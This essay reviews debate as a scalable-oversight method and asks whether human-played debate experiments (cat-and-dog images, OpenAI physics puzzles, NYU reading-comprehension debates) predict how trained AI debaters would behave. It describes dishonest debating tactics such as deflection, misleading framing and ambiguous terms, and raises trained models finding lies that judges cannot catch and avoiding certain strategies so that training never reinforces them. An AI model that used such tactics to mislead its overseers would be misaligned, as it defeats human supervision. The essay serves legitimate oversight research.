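# What debates between people show about debates between AI systems

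## Debate experiments in which people play the models

Debate is a proposed method of supervising AI systems that know more than the people in charge of them. Two systems argue for opposing answers to a question, and a judge who knows less than either, whether a person or a weaker model, decides which answer is right. Researchers use the term scalable oversight for the underlying problem of giving a system accurate feedback during training when no person can check its work directly. The idea of debate dates from 2018, and *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026), a theoretical paper on how to design the rules, still counts it among the primary approaches to the problem.

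Much of the early evidence about debate came from experiments in which people played the part of language models, because the models of the time could not argue. Researchers then drew conclusions about AI systems from what the people did. They need to justify those conclusions, since a student who defends a wrong answer for an afternoon differs in many ways from a system trained to win.

### The protocol and its central claim

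In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) describe a game in which two debaters see a question and each state an answer. They take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit, and a judge reads the exchange and names a winner. The judge's instructions can be as simple as choosing the debater "who said the most useful true thing". The game is zero-sum (one side's gain is the other's loss), so a debater gains nothing by letting an opponent's false claim pass. After training, users can skip the debate and take the system's opening answer.

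"AI Safety via Debate" gives the example of a question about where to go on vacation. One debater proposes Alaska and the other Bali, which sounds warmer. The first objects that the judge's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and the second replies that an expedited service takes only two weeks. The judge had not thought of either point but can follow both. The debaters pursue only one of many possible lines of argument, and if both are good at the game, they pick the line that decides the answer. Similarly, a novice at Go cannot evaluate a professional's move but can watch two professionals finish the game and count the score.

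A mathematical example shows how debate can help a weak judge settle a question too large to check directly. Suppose the question is how many prime numbers there are below 2<sup>n</sup>, and the judge can test one number at a time but cannot test them all. One debater claims a total for the whole range and a count for each half. If the total is wrong, at least one of the half counts must be wrong too, and the opponent points to it. The first debater then has to split that half, and so on. After n splits the two sides disagree about a single number, so the judge needs to do only some addition and one primality test. Irving and colleagues prove more generally that, under optimal play, a judge restricted to polynomial time can settle any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory. Without an opposing debater, a judge who can only check one system's answer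 is limited to NP, the class of problems whose solutions are easy to verify. Irving and colleagues offer this result as an analogy, because the proof assumes debaters of unlimited ability and a judge who makes no mistakes.

There is no such theorem for human judges and ordinary questions, so the proposal depends on what Irving and colleagues call their central claim, that in this game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If that is true, a lying debater tends to get caught, so training a system to win also trains it to tell the truth. Otherwise, training rewards falsehoods that the judge cannot detect. Irving and colleagues say the claim is empirical and may hold in some settings and fail in others.

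### Why people took the models' place

In 2018 nobody could test the claim with AI systems that argued in language, and the one machine experiment in the original paper used images instead. Two programs saw a picture of a handwritten digit, and the judge, an image classifier, saw only the pixels they revealed, one per turn. One program argued for the true digit and the other for a false one. With six pixels revealed, the honest program won on 88.9 per cent of the images, whereas the same classifier identified the digit correctly 59.4 per cent of the time from six random pixels. This is only very weak evidence about whether a person can follow an argument.

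Debate is meant for systems that are more capable than their judges, but volunteers who play the debaters are not more capable than the volunteer who judges them. Irving and colleagues addressed this by giving the debaters information that the judge cannot see and restricting how much of it they can pass on, so that a gap in knowledge takes the place of the gap in ability. The substitute is imperfect, because a judge who finally sees the hidden information will usually understand it at once, whereas the judge of a very advanced system might see everything and still not understand it.

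The first game in which people played the models used photographs of cats and dogs. Only the debaters see the photograph. One argues for the correct animal and the other for the wrong one. They talk in ordinary language and can draw rectangles on the judge's blank frame. They may lie about anything. Each may also reveal one pixel during the game, and that pixel is always genuine.

Suppose the honest debater says that the centre of a small rectangle is the cat's green eye. The dishonest debater cannot accept an eye there, so he says it is a blade of grass in front of a dog. The honest debater answers that grass would continue above or below such a thin rectangle, and there is no green in either place. The dispute narrows to the colour of a single point, and the honest debater reveals that pixel and wins. Being allowed to reveal only one pixel is less of a restriction than it seems, because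 a debater who hears a false claim about a colour can reveal the pixel to expose it, and one who doesn't has more or less conceded the claim.

The researchers played this informally, found lying extremely difficult, and left formal experiments for later. OpenAI's *AI safety via debate* (2018), a short public account with the same title as the paper, adds that players in these first human debates usually limited how fast the judge could ask for information. They did this to be fair to the liar, because a person needs time to invent a detailed lie.

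### Irving and Askell's proposal

A year later Irving and Askell (2019), in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, turned the stopgap into a research programme. They proposed using people as both debaters and the judge, finding out which rules and which judges favour the truth, and applying the lessons once machines could argue. They compared this to the "Wizard of Oz" technique in human-computer interaction research, in which a hidden person plays the machine, except that in their experiments everyone would know the roles were played by people. The essay is cautious about applying the lessons to machines, but OpenAI's accompanying announcement, *AI safety needs social scientists* (2019), states without qualification that lessons from the human case "can be transferred to ML".

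Irving and Askell wanted to know whether, for a given task and judge, the winning strategy is honest. If an experimenter picks debaters at random, the honest side may win only because no debater has learned to lie well. They suggested training the debaters by letting them practise against one another and keeping those who won most, but admitted that even then a better strategy might exist that nobody had found.

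These experiments also place conditions on the task. The experimenters must know the true answer to score the result. The wrong answer must be plausible, and the debaters must know more than the judge. Neither side should be able to write out a complete proof within the limit, since that would leave nothing to debate. The judge also needs some facts to check, so a coin flip that the judge never sees would not be a useful topic. These conditions conflict with each other, and experts who know enough to debate an interesting question may have no practice at arguing for a false answer.

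Irving and Askell describe two informal trials with experts in theoretical computer science and lay judges. In the first, even the layperson who was present throughout sided with the liar. That judge had misunderstood the question, and the honest debater never noticed. In the second, on how fast a quantum computer could solve a standard problem in logic, they let a judge ask questions during the debate, and every judge identified the honest debater. Two debates on different questions cannot settle anything, but they suggest that an honest debater can lose for reasons unrelated to how good the lie is, and that the rules deserve as much attention as the debaters.

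OpenAI took up the programme the same year. Barnes, Christiano and colleagues ran debates between people in late 2019, and their account, *Writeup*, calls the expert debaters "stand-ins for highly capable ML systems". The team first tried hidden texts, then moved to short physics puzzles, such as whether the water level changes when a floating ice cube with an air bubble inside it melts. The concepts in such puzzles confuse the judge even when no facts are hidden, so the puzzles are closer than a hidden photograph to the case of a debater who "thinks better" than the judge. The team wanted judges to find the correct answer more than 90 per cent of the time, with at most ten minutes to read and decide.

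The largest step came from New York University, where Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) recruited members of the university's debating team for *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*. They described their human debaters as "a proxy for future, powerful AI systems". The questions came from QuALITY, a set of hard reading-comprehension questions about long stories. The debaters could read the story, but the judge could see only short quotations from it, which the software verified. The design resembles the cat and dog game, with a hidden story in place of the photograph and quotations in place of the pixel.

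### Assigned liars and the consultancy baseline

In the original proposal, the debaters choose their own answers and may both choose the same one, so neither has to lie. Irving and colleagues hoped that well-trained systems would both give the true answer and compete only over who could argue for it more convincingly. In their experiments, however, the experimenter assigns the correct answer to one debater and a wrong answer to the other.

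Experimenters assign one debater to lie because people often tell the truth by inclination. Left to choose, two volunteers might both argue honestly, and the experimenter would learn nothing about whether lying wins debates. Irving and colleagues argue that if the honest agent wins against any liar, then honesty is the optimal strategy, and an agent trained to optimal play would become honest. The weakness in applying this argument is that an experiment tests honesty only against the liars who took part, not against every possible liar. The terms "honest debater" and "dishonest debater" refer to the assigned roles and imply nothing about character. Judge accuracy is the share of debates in which the judge ends by favouring the correct answer.

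An accuracy figure also needs a baseline, and Michael and colleagues introduced consultancy to provide one. The judge questions a single expert, the consultant, who argues for the correct answer half of the time and for a wrong one the other half. A judge who always believed the consultant, or never did, would therefore be right in 50 per cent of cases. The consultant may write twice as much per turn as a debater, so that a round contains the same amount of argument in both conditions. Any difference in accuracy between debate and consultancy is then due to the presence of an opponent who can answer back. In the New York experiment, judges were more accurate with debate.

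Michael and colleagues designed the consultancy baseline as a worst case of reinforcement learning from human feedback, the common method in which people rate a model's outputs and training pushes the model towards whatever they rate highly. If the raters cannot distinguish true from false, the model learns to sound truthful. A real assistant would probably be right more than half the time, so a win over consultancy does not show that debate beats an ordinary helpful model. Later studies kept the baseline but replaced the human debaters with models. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024) used models in every role, and Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, used the model Claude Opus 4.5 as consultant and as both debaters.

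### From human play to trained models

External validity is the extent to which a result holds outside the conditions that produced it. Irving and Askell named it as a basic worry about their own programme. They wanted results from all-human debates that would still hold when future AI systems replaced the human debaters, and they called this "a hard ask". The inference from human debates to AI debates has two steps, and either can fail without the other.

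The first inference is from how certain people played to how the best possible debaters would play. Game theorists describe best play by an equilibrium, a pair of strategies in which neither side can do better by changing only its own. In a two-player zero-sum game, every equilibrium gives the same expected result, so we can speak of the outcome under best play. In *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, Kovařík and Carey (2019) call a debate design truth-promoting if the answer that wins at equilibrium is always true. This definition doesn't depend on how often honest people beat dishonest people, so a human experiment is evidence about whether a design meets it only to the extent that the players came close to equilibrium.

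Michael and colleagues showed judges the correct answer after every debate so that the judges could correct their mistakes and the data would approach "the Nash equilibrium between humans". Even if this had fully succeeded, the data would have shown only the best that people can do against other people. Barnes and colleagues planned to try the most devious dishonest strategies they could think of, but conceded in a footnote that a format that survived all of them might still fail with superhuman debaters.

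Even if best play is honest, a second step is needed to show that trained models will be honest. The proposed training method is self-play, in which a model debates copies of itself and is rewarded for winning. Self-play produced superhuman Go programs, but Irving and colleagues knew of no theory that guarantees it converges to equilibrium. They describe a cycle that could prevent convergence: both debaters learn to be honest, they forget how to expose lies because they get no practice, and then one of them returns to lying and wins for a while. Real systems would in any case only approximate best play, and Irving and colleagues called the hope that near-best play is also honest "far from a solid argument". The post *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* adds that a debater might avoid trying certain highly rewarded strategies so that training never reinforces them. In that case,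 the equilibrium would not reliably predict the model's behaviour.

Some notation makes it easier to see what a human experiment leaves open. Fix a judge and a task. Let h be the skill of the honest debater and d the skill of the dishonest one, and write A(h, d) for judge accuracy. An experiment with people measures A at human values, say h₁ and d₁. What matters for AI safety is A at the values of trained models, h₂ and d₂. The difference between them splits into two parts:

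A(h₂, d₂) − A(h₁, d₁) = [A(h₂, d₁) − A(h₁, d₁)] + [A(h₂, d₂) − A(h₂, d₁)]

The first bracket is the effect of replacing the honest person with a model while a person still argues the dishonest side. The second is the effect of then replacing the dishonest person with a model too. If models are better than people in both roles, the first should be positive and the second negative, and the sign of their sum depends on which is larger in magnitude. An all-human experiment at a single level of skill measures neither. The central claim implies that A stays high as both skills approach their maximum, but not that it does so when the debaters are mismatched. Irving and colleagues warn that a much stronger debater may lie in ways that the other cannot refute. They expected self-play to keep the sides matched, because the same network plays both. That gives the sides equal general ability, but the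 network could still be better at defending true answers than false ones, or the reverse.

The notation captures the difference in skill directly, but consistency is harder to fit in. A person has to keep an invented story straight from memory over several rounds, and nobody can copy a person halfway through a debate. Barnes and colleagues wanted a rule under which a debater questions separate copies of the opponent, who cannot coordinate, and quotes any contradictions to the judge. This is simple to arrange with models, but with people they had to approximate it, for instance by replaying the debate from an earlier point and trusting both sides to act in good faith.

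People and AI systems may also use different strategies. Competitive debaters lose credit for every argument they leave unanswered, whereas a debater in Irving and colleagues' game only needs to refute one. People bring their habits from competitive debate into the game, but a system trained only on wins and losses won't necessarily learn them, and it may find ways of winning that no person would think to try.

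Reluctance to lie is a possible flaw in debate experiments with models as well as in those with people. People may dislike lying, whereas debate training rewards models only for persuading the judge. However, present-day models have already been trained to be truthful before they debate. Carro and colleagues had to require each debater to argue in line with an assigned general position, because two truthful models might otherwise have drifted towards the same view in different words.

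Finally, a judge may give the same argument more or less weight when a machine makes it, or may catch a human liar by hesitation or tone, which a model's transcript would not contain. In that case, A would be a different function for people and for models, and debaters of equal skill could produce different accuracies.

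## The case that human debates are a sound proxy

The researchers who used human debaters knew that people and models differ in these ways. They defended the proxy by arguing that most of the game stays the same, since a person still judges, the debaters have the same goal, and who has to lie is still chosen at random. They also argued that practised human debaters were the best liars available in 2023.

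The argument depends mostly on the judge. In *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, Irving and Askell describe debate as an amplifier that helps a strong judge reach better answers than she could alone, but worsens a weak judge's biases because the debaters learn to play to them. Debate may therefore work only if the judge's ability is above some threshold, though they call this just an intuition. If they are right, the main unknown is whether people are above that threshold. Since that is a question about people, experimenters can study it without AI models.

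The incentive also carries over, at least in form. The plan is to reward each AI debater according to the judge's final confidence in its answer. In *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*, a talk on the New York University experiment, Bowman (2023) said the human debaters had similar incentives, "just with cookies and praise instead of actual RL reward" (RL is reinforcement learning). Random assignment of sides gives the judge no reason to favour either answer beforehand. It also means that neither the honest nor the dishonest role gets more skilled people on average. Self-play is meant to provide the same balance for models.

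Bowman said that until shortly before the talk, models could barely handle stories as long as those in the experiment. Michael and colleagues wanted the strongest debaters they could find. They also tried GPT-4, but it was much less convincing than people when it argued for wrong answers. On this view, skilled students in 2023 were a better guide than that year's models to the models of a few years later.

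A later talk by a member of the team, *Empirical Progress on Debate*, explains how a test on ordinary reading questions could provide evidence about superhuman systems. The experimenter checks whether debate raises a non-expert judge's accuracy to an expert's level. If it does, that is some evidence that the same procedure would raise an expert's accuracy above that level, which nobody can check directly.

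One weakness in this case is that people might judge only some of the debates used to train AI debaters. Michael and colleagues propose to train them against an AI judge that imitates human verdicts, with people continuing to supervise that judge. Human debates have no equivalent of the errors the AI judge could make in imitating people.

### The New York experiment

The nineteen participants served as both debaters and judges, and all were employees of the university at the time. Twelve were undergraduates from the debating team with at least a year of competitive experience. Six belonged to the research team, and one was a master's student who had studied Jewish legal reasoning and argumentation for six years. The main experiment ran from February to August 2023.

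Michael and colleagues chose QuALITY questions that most readers got wrong with 45 seconds to search the story, and that every reader got right with unlimited time. They kept only questions that the readers with unlimited time had marked as needing more than a sentence or two of context, so that a single quotation would rarely be enough to answer them. The stories were science fiction and averaged about 27,700 characters. Judges could not guess the answers from general knowledge, and in 91 per cent of debates their opening estimate was between 45 and 55 per cent.

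The judge begins by stating a probability for each answer. Each debater then writes an opening statement without seeing the other's. The judge, debater A and debater B then take turns until the judge stops the debate. Each debater may write up to 750 characters a turn, of which up to 250 may be quotations that the software has verified. The judge can ask questions or demand a longer quotation, and the debaters see the judge's current probabilities. Dishonest debaters often took longer to write, so the software released the two speeches together to hide the delay.

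The judge's score is

S = log₂(p) − 0.05t,

where p is the probability that the judge finally gives to the correct answer and t is the number of times the judge chose to continue. Suppose a judge continues twice and stops at 80 per cent for answer A. If A is correct, she scores log₂(0.8) − 0.10 = −0.42. If B is correct, she scores log₂(0.2) − 0.10 = −2.42. Provided that 80 per cent is her true belief, she expects 0.8 × (−0.42) + 0.2 × (−2.42) = −0.82. If she claimed 99 per cent on the same evidence, her expected score would fall to −1.44, because she would score −6.74 in the one case in five where she was wrong. The rule therefore rewards judges for reporting what they believe. The penalty for continuing is mild: a judge at 90 per cent gains on average from another round if it would bring her to 92 per cent.

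A debater's score is log₂ of the probability that the judge assigns to the debater's answer. The score has no length penalty, because a penalty would reward debaters who expected to lose for losing quickly. Michael and colleagues kept separate leaderboards for judges, honest debaters and dishonest debaters, and asked everyone to maximise their average score. They paid judges by the hour regardless of score, so a low score affected only a judge's place on the leaderboard.

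The results for the two human conditions are below, with confidence intervals calculated from the reported figures using Wilson's method, which suits proportions.

| | Human debate | Human consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions | 154 | 96 |
| Judge accuracy | 84% | 74% |
| 95% confidence interval | 78–89% | 64–82% |
| Average number of rounds | 2.7 | 4.0 |
| Average share of the story quoted | 3.5% | 5.8% |
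| Average judge score | −0.89 | −1.24 |
| Calibration error | 0.11 | 0.17 |

Debates were 68 per cent as long as consultancies, even though consultants quoted more of the story in each round. Michael and colleagues suggest that a judge has little reason to believe a consultant's claim without evidence, whereas in a debate the opponent's failure to refute a claim is a reason to believe it. If so, people were using the mechanism that debate relies on. The judges' scores were less impressive. A judge who stops immediately at 50 per cent scores −1, and the average judge of a consultancy scored lower than that. The average judge of a debate scored only a little above −1, partly because a logarithmic rule penalises confident mistakes so heavily.

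Calibration error measures how far stated confidence is from actual accuracy. The researchers group verdicts by confidence into bands of ten percentage points and average the gap across bands. Debate also did better than consultancy on this measure, but judges of human debates who were at least 95 per cent sure were right only 88 per cent of the time. By Bowman's count, judges who had come in for several hours a week over months confidently chose the wrong answer on 6 or 7 per cent of the questions. These errors matter more than the average gap, because an overseer can set aside verdicts the judge is unsure about but gets no warning of a confident mistake.

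Some of the questions were faulty. After each debate, the debaters rated whether the official answer was correct, and they called it a toss-up in about 10 per cent of cases and wrong in about 3 per cent. From these ratings, Michael and colleagues estimated that a perfect judge would reach about 92.5 per cent accuracy. They add that the true ceiling may be higher, since debaters can sometimes guess which answer the question writer intended.

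### What 250 verdicts can support

The interval for debate excludes both 50 per cent and the estimated ceiling of 92.5 per cent. Judges therefore did much better than chance, and sampling error is unlikely to explain their whole shortfall from the ceiling.

The comparison with consultancy is more fragile. Michael and colleagues report p = 0.04, meaning that a gap at least this large would appear about 4 per cent of the time if the two conditions were equally accurate. That figure matches 130 correct verdicts out of 154 in debate and 71 out of 96 in consultancy. These counts give a 95 per cent interval for the gap of about zero to 21 percentage points. The continuity correction, a standard adjustment for modest counts, raises p to about 0.06. If the true gap is ten points, an experiment of this size would detect it slightly less than half the time, and a reliable test would need about 260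 sessions in each condition.

These calculations also assume that the verdicts are independent, which they were not, because the same 19 people appear throughout and the debates covered only about 54 stories. Michael and colleagues checked for this and found that the choice of story or question explained little of the variation. Judges differed a great deal, and the best two were right in all 36 debates they judged. A model that allowed for differences between judges still gave a significant gap, though only just (p = 0.0487).

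The order of the two formats is harder to correct for. The team added consultancy only in June 2023, when participants were experienced at judging debates but still learning to judge consultancies, which could have widened the gap. The consultancies also came at the end of the project, when everyone knew this kind of story and question better, which could have narrowed it.

A sample this small is also likely to miss rare failures. A failure that never occurs in 154 debates could still have a true rate as high as about 2 per cent. Michael and colleagues saw no serious problem with obfuscated arguments, which are long arguments containing a flaw that neither debater can locate. In an online comment, Irving called the oversight experiments since the original debate paper "too underpowered in various ways to detect the problem".

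### Two studies in which arguments did not help

The New York result came after two negative ones, also from experiments with human debaters and QuALITY stories. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) hired 14 experienced freelance writers. Each wrote arguments of up to 500 characters for assigned answers and chose one to three supporting quotations. When a judge chose the answer a writer had argued for, the writer earned 10 cents if it was correct and 50 cents if it was wrong, since arguing for a wrong answer is harder. The released data contain 2,944 arguments, two for each question.

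The 194 judges were online crowd workers. Unlike the judges in New York, they could see the whole story, but for only 90 seconds. Some saw the story alone, some also saw the quotations, and some also saw both the quotations and the arguments. Parrish and colleagues reported accuracy separately by how the researchers had chosen the wrong answer: because it had fooled hurried readers, because readers of the full story had named it the most tempting alternative, or for both reasons.

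| Reason for picking the wrong answer | Story only | Story and quotations | Story, quotations and arguments |
|---|---|---|---|
| It fooled hurried readers | 70.2% | 74.0% | 71.2% |
| Full readers found it most tempting | 62.5% | 72.3% | 67.7% |
| Both | 68.0% | 73.3% | 71.7% |

Quotations helped in every row, and adding the arguments reduced the gain. With well over a thousand questions and three judges per question, a benefit as large as ten points would almost certainly have shown up.

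Parrish and colleagues suspected that the two arguments failed because neither answered the other. They tested this later that year in *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022), where new writers added a counter-argument to each of the old arguments. To improve the judging, they tried out 32 judges, kept the better half, and gave them five minutes for each judgment. Judges could abstain, and the payments made answering worthwhile only above a confidence of 60 per cent in one round and 75 per cent in another.

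The counter-arguments did not help either. In the round with the lower threshold, judges who read everything were right 72.2 per cent of the time, wrong 20.7 per cent, and abstained otherwise. Judges who saw only the story and quotations were right 74.8 per cent of the time and wrong 17.5 per cent. With the higher threshold, both groups abstained more, and each was right on 83 per cent of the questions it answered. None of the differences in accuracy between judges with and without arguments was statistically significant.

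Careless writing does not obviously explain the result. The researchers rated a sample of the arguments from 1 to 10, and each kind of argument averaged above 7. About 90 per cent of counter-arguments for correct answers, and 85 per cent of those for wrong answers, responded directly to the argument they were meant to rebut.

### Whether the protocol made the difference

The two sets of results conflict less directly than their titles suggest, because the baselines differ. Parrish and colleagues compared judges who had arguments with judges who had the same quotations but no arguments. Michael and colleagues compared debate with consultancy. In a debate, each answer has someone looking for quotations that support it, whereas a dishonest consultant can leave out the decisive passage. Better quotations, the one thing that helped in the earlier studies, could therefore explain debate's entire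 advantage over consultancy. Ruling this out would require a condition in which judges see both debaters' quotations but neither the story nor the arguments. The New York experiment had no such condition.

Michael and colleagues offer three other explanations. Their debates could run longer, their judges could ask questions, and their judges could not read the story.

The length of a debate alone explains little. Adding a second turn did not help the judges in the follow-up by Parrish and colleagues, and the New York debates averaged only 2.7 rounds. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) reports a similar result for models, with judges equally accurate whether the trained debaters had one turn or two. However, Michael and colleagues put less weight on the number of turns than on whether the debaters know which turn is the last. In New York,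 the judge could always ask for another round, so a debater who lied had to expect a rebuttal. In a fixed two-turn format, the debater who writes the final speech knows that no rebuttal will follow. None of these comparisons tests open-ended debates against fixed-length ones.

The evidence that questions from the judge matter is informal but more specific. In early trials, the New York team had debaters argue without input from the judge. The debaters could not tell whether they had refuted a point, so they kept repeating the same arguments. Judges had basic confusions that nobody cleared up, and debates often ended too soon because the honest debater overestimated how convincing their case was. A similar confusion had also spoiled Irving and Askell's first trial with experts. The crowd workers had no way to report a misunderstanding, and the writers had finished before judging began. This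 explanation is plausible, but neither team published a comparison of accuracy with and without questions.

The evidence about access to the story is better. Judges in the one-turn study were right more than 60 per cent of the time with the story alone, so they could answer some questions without help. Those who saw the arguments took a median of 57 seconds, against 54 for those who saw only the quotations. Three seconds is too short to read two paragraphs, so many judges must have skimmed the arguments or spent less time on the rest. Of 91 judges who answered a survey afterwards, 21 said they had ignored the arguments from the start or given up on them.

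The numbers do not fit this explanation perfectly, though. If judges did not need the arguments because they had the story, the arguments should have helped most on the questions where the story helped least. Those questions are in the middle row of the table, where judges with the story alone scored 62.5 per cent. But adding arguments to the quotations lowered accuracy on them by 4.6 points, more than on either of the other two kinds of question. This group may be small, and the pattern could be noise, but it suggests that some judges read the arguments and were misled.

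The studies differ in other ways. The New York judges had months of practice and met regularly to discuss debates that had gone wrong. They also debated themselves, so they knew what a dishonest debater would try. The crowd workers were paid per task, and their accuracy rose by about four points between their first ten tasks and their last ten. The protocol probably explains much of the difference in results, but the researchers changed so much at once that nobody can tell which changes mattered.

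### What carries over to other debaters

The notation A(h, d) in the previous section holds the judge and the task fixed, but the human record shows that the protocol must be held fixed too. A change of rules can plausibly determine whether arguments help at all, even when the debaters' skill stays the same. The figure of 84 per cent comes from one set of rules, one kind of question and one group of practised judges, so it is not a forecast for debates between models under other rules.

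Some of the lessons should carry over to debates between models better than the figure does, because they address the limitations of the judge, who is still human. A judge who has misread the question will go wrong whoever is arguing, so letting judges ask questions ought to help with models as well. Verified quotations should also help, because the software checks them the same way whoever supplied them.

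Judges' skills transfer less well from one kind of debater to another. In Michael and colleagues' feedback meetings, participants worked out separate advice for human and AI opponents. One tip was to ask an AI debater to summarise the whole story, since it might give away the correct answer. This relies on how a particular model was trained and could stop working with the next model.

Irving and colleagues wanted judges to rule against any debater caught in a lie. Michael and colleagues dropped that rule because honest people misread stories and make mistakes. They asked judges to work out which answer the question writer had marked as correct, and they note that a judge's verdict then depends on what the judge believes about the debaters' behaviour and skill. A judge who expects honest mistakes will forgive a false statement that would be damning from a debater who never makes honest mistakes.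 This is one way the same argument could carry different weight coming from a machine. It weakens the strongest part of the case for the proxy, which is that the judge is human in both settings, because a human judge may not reason about machines and people in the same way.

*Empirical Progress on Debate* still treats the human result as evidence that developers should use debate for hard tasks once models are strong enough for it to matter, but warns that the result comes from a single domain. The judges also had no prior opinion to overcome, and the debaters' only sure advantage over them was having read the story. Within those limits, the experiment shows that two skilled people with opposite aims can lead an uninformed judge to the right answer most of the time. Whether stronger debaters could do the same depends on what arguments the dishonest ones would find, and Michael and colleagues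 accept that there may be winning lies their debaters never discovered.

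## The case that human liars are too weak

Training rewards an AI debater for winning, across far more debates than any person could take part in, so it is in effect a search for whatever wins. A trained model may find lies that the students in New York never thought of. According to this objection, judges in human debates mostly faced poor liars, so we learn little from their accuracy about how judges would do against the best available lie.

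### Beating the liars at hand

Honesty is the best strategy in a debate only if it beats every dishonest strategy, and the human debaters in an experiment may never use the strongest one. Suppose the dishonest debaters know nine ways to defend a wrong answer, and judges see through each of them 84 per cent of the time. Judges would see through a tenth way only 30 per cent of the time, but none of the debaters think of it. The experimenter reports an accuracy of 84 per cent. A model that tries all ten in training will settle on the tenth, and accuracy will fall to 30 per cent.

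When the protocol, the judge and the honest debater are held fixed, the judge's accuracy depends on the dishonest debater's strategy. A human experiment estimates the judge's average accuracy over the strategies that people used. Training pushes a model towards the strategy that makes the judge least accurate, among all those it can find. If the model can also use every strategy that people used, the human average is an upper bound on the judge's accuracy against that worst-case strategy, but the actual accuracy may be much lower.

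Researchers have come closer to measuring the minimum in a very simple game. In the experiment with handwritten digits by Irving and colleagues, the liar was a search program that explored 10,000 continuations before each move, with full access to the judge. It could also choose its lie, because the researchers played out all nine wrong digits and gave the liar the win if any of them fooled the judge. Human liars cannot try an argument on the judge beforehand, and in New York the researchers chose a tempting wrong answer for them. In the digit game, the honest side won 88.9 per cent of the time when the liar had to name its false digit at the start, but only 74.4 per cent when the liar could leave its claim open and win with any wrong digit.

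When a judge picks the right answer, the honest debater may have argued well or the dishonest one may have argued badly. If the dishonest debaters in New York missed winning lies or gave up too easily, as Michael and colleagues think possible, the high accuracy partly reflects those mistakes. The team could not estimate how often this happened. To recognise such a mistake, someone has to invent a better lie, then guess whether the judge would have believed it and whether the honest debater would have rebutted it.

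The error analysis by Michael and colleagues doesn't fill this gap, because it covers only the debates that judges got wrong. In 46 per cent of those, the honest debater had failed to use important evidence. They take this as a sign that accuracy could rise with more skilled debaters, though they expect dishonest debaters to improve as well. The mistakes that lost dishonest debaters the debate would be in the about 130 debates that judges got right.

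### Early doubts about human liars

When Irving and colleagues proposed using human debaters in 2018, they already suspected that people may prefer to tell the truth, so they assigned the sides at random. Random assignment makes someone argue for the wrong answer but doesn't ensure that she does it well.

In *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, Irving and Askell describe a trick that ruins the cat and dog game. The judge gives each player 15 seconds to name as many details of the photograph as possible. The honest player describes what he sees, but a human liar has to invent details that fit together, and few people can do that quickly. The honest player then wins for a reason unrelated to the strength of his case. The trick would not work on a language model, which writes an invented detail as quickly as a true one. Hiding such delays from the judge, as the New York software did, removes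 this sign of lying but does not make the lies any better.

Irving and Askell worry that experts may have practised only telling the truth. Law, politics and philosophy may be exceptions, because people in those fields may learn to build a coherent but misleading story. Recruiting from a university debating team was a sensible response, since competitive debaters regularly defend positions they did not choose. However, those positions usually have some merit, and a false statement about the plot of a story may have none.

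By 2023, Michael and colleagues thought the problem might not be solvable with human debaters. They couldn't put enough pressure on their debaters to win to find the strongest dishonest strategies, and they thought finding them might become practical only with AI systems that debate well. They also warned against training only models that are already helpful and honest, because powerful lies might then appear only once systems had become much more capable, and honest debaters would have had no practice at countering them.

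### Practised liars in the OpenAI physics debates

The physics debates at OpenAI came closest to giving human liars a fair chance. Barnes and colleagues spent months trying to find flaws in their own debate rules. They wanted questions that the debaters could answer reliably but attentive judges often could not, and that had no single decisive argument for the right answer. They took the questions from *Thinking Physics*, a book of short puzzles that need little mathematics. The debaters were researchers and contractors who understood the physics.

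At first, debaters took turns writing statements of up to 350 characters, and the team planned to show the transcripts to online crowd workers. The workers hurried, so the team brought in careful, motivated judges who could question the debaters and spent about an hour on each debate. The debates still did not work reliably, so poor judging cannot have been the only problem.

Much of the trouble came from deflection. In one debate about a floating iceberg, the honest debater asked whether the water level would still stay the same after the ice melted if its density varied from place to place. To avoid answering, the dishonest debater pretended not to understand what "varying" meant and asked another question. Judges lost track of which objections the debaters had dealt with. Barnes told the podcast host Daniel Filan in a 2021 interview that reading more closely would not necessarily have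 helped. If two physicists each say that the other has made a mistake, a listener who doesn't understand the problem can't tell which mistake to ask about.

Dishonest debaters also gained by choosing how to frame the problem. They broke it down in a misleading way, then made claims that were each true but led to the wrong answer. Honest debaters who spent the debate attacking this framing did worse than those who made their own case.

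The team replaced free conversation with a fixed structure. Both debaters simultaneously wrote an argument of two to four claims, in at most 250 characters, and then objected to each other's claims. The next round dealt with one disputed objection, and later rounds continued to narrow the debate until it reached a small disagreement that decided the whole debate. To be cautious, the team let the dishonest debater choose which objection to pursue.

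This structure helped against deflection but made ambiguity more useful to the liar, because each round left out most of the context. The team illustrated the problem with prime numbers. Suppose a dishonest debater claims there are five primes up to 10, when there are only four (2, 3, 5 and 7). He says that three of them are between 0 and 5 and two are between 5 and 10. If challenged on the lower range, he lists 2, 3 and 5. If challenged on the upper range, he lists 5 and 7. Each reply is reasonable alone, but together they count 5 twice.

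The same thing happened in earnest in a debate about an iceberg that contained a large air bubble. The dishonest debater argued that when the air escapes, the iceberg sinks lower and its displacement increases, so the water spills over. "The iceberg" could mean the ice and the air together, or only the ice. The displacement of the ice alone does increase, but this does not make the water spill over. An increase in the displacement of the ice and air together would, but none occurs. The dishonest debater used whichever meaning suited the part of the argument under attack, and the character limit left the honest debater too little room to explain the switch reliably.

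The repair was cross-examination, which lets a debater question copies of the opponent. Each copy dates from the moment the opponent made the statement, so it does not know which part of the argument is now in dispute and can't choose the convenient meaning. If the copies consistently say "only the ice", the honest debater attacks the step from displacement to spilling. If they consistently say "ice and air", the honest debater attacks the claim that displacement increases. If their answers vary, the honest debater shows the judge the contradiction. Barnes and colleagues found this promising in several practical examples, and the reason it works does not depend on how clever the liar is.

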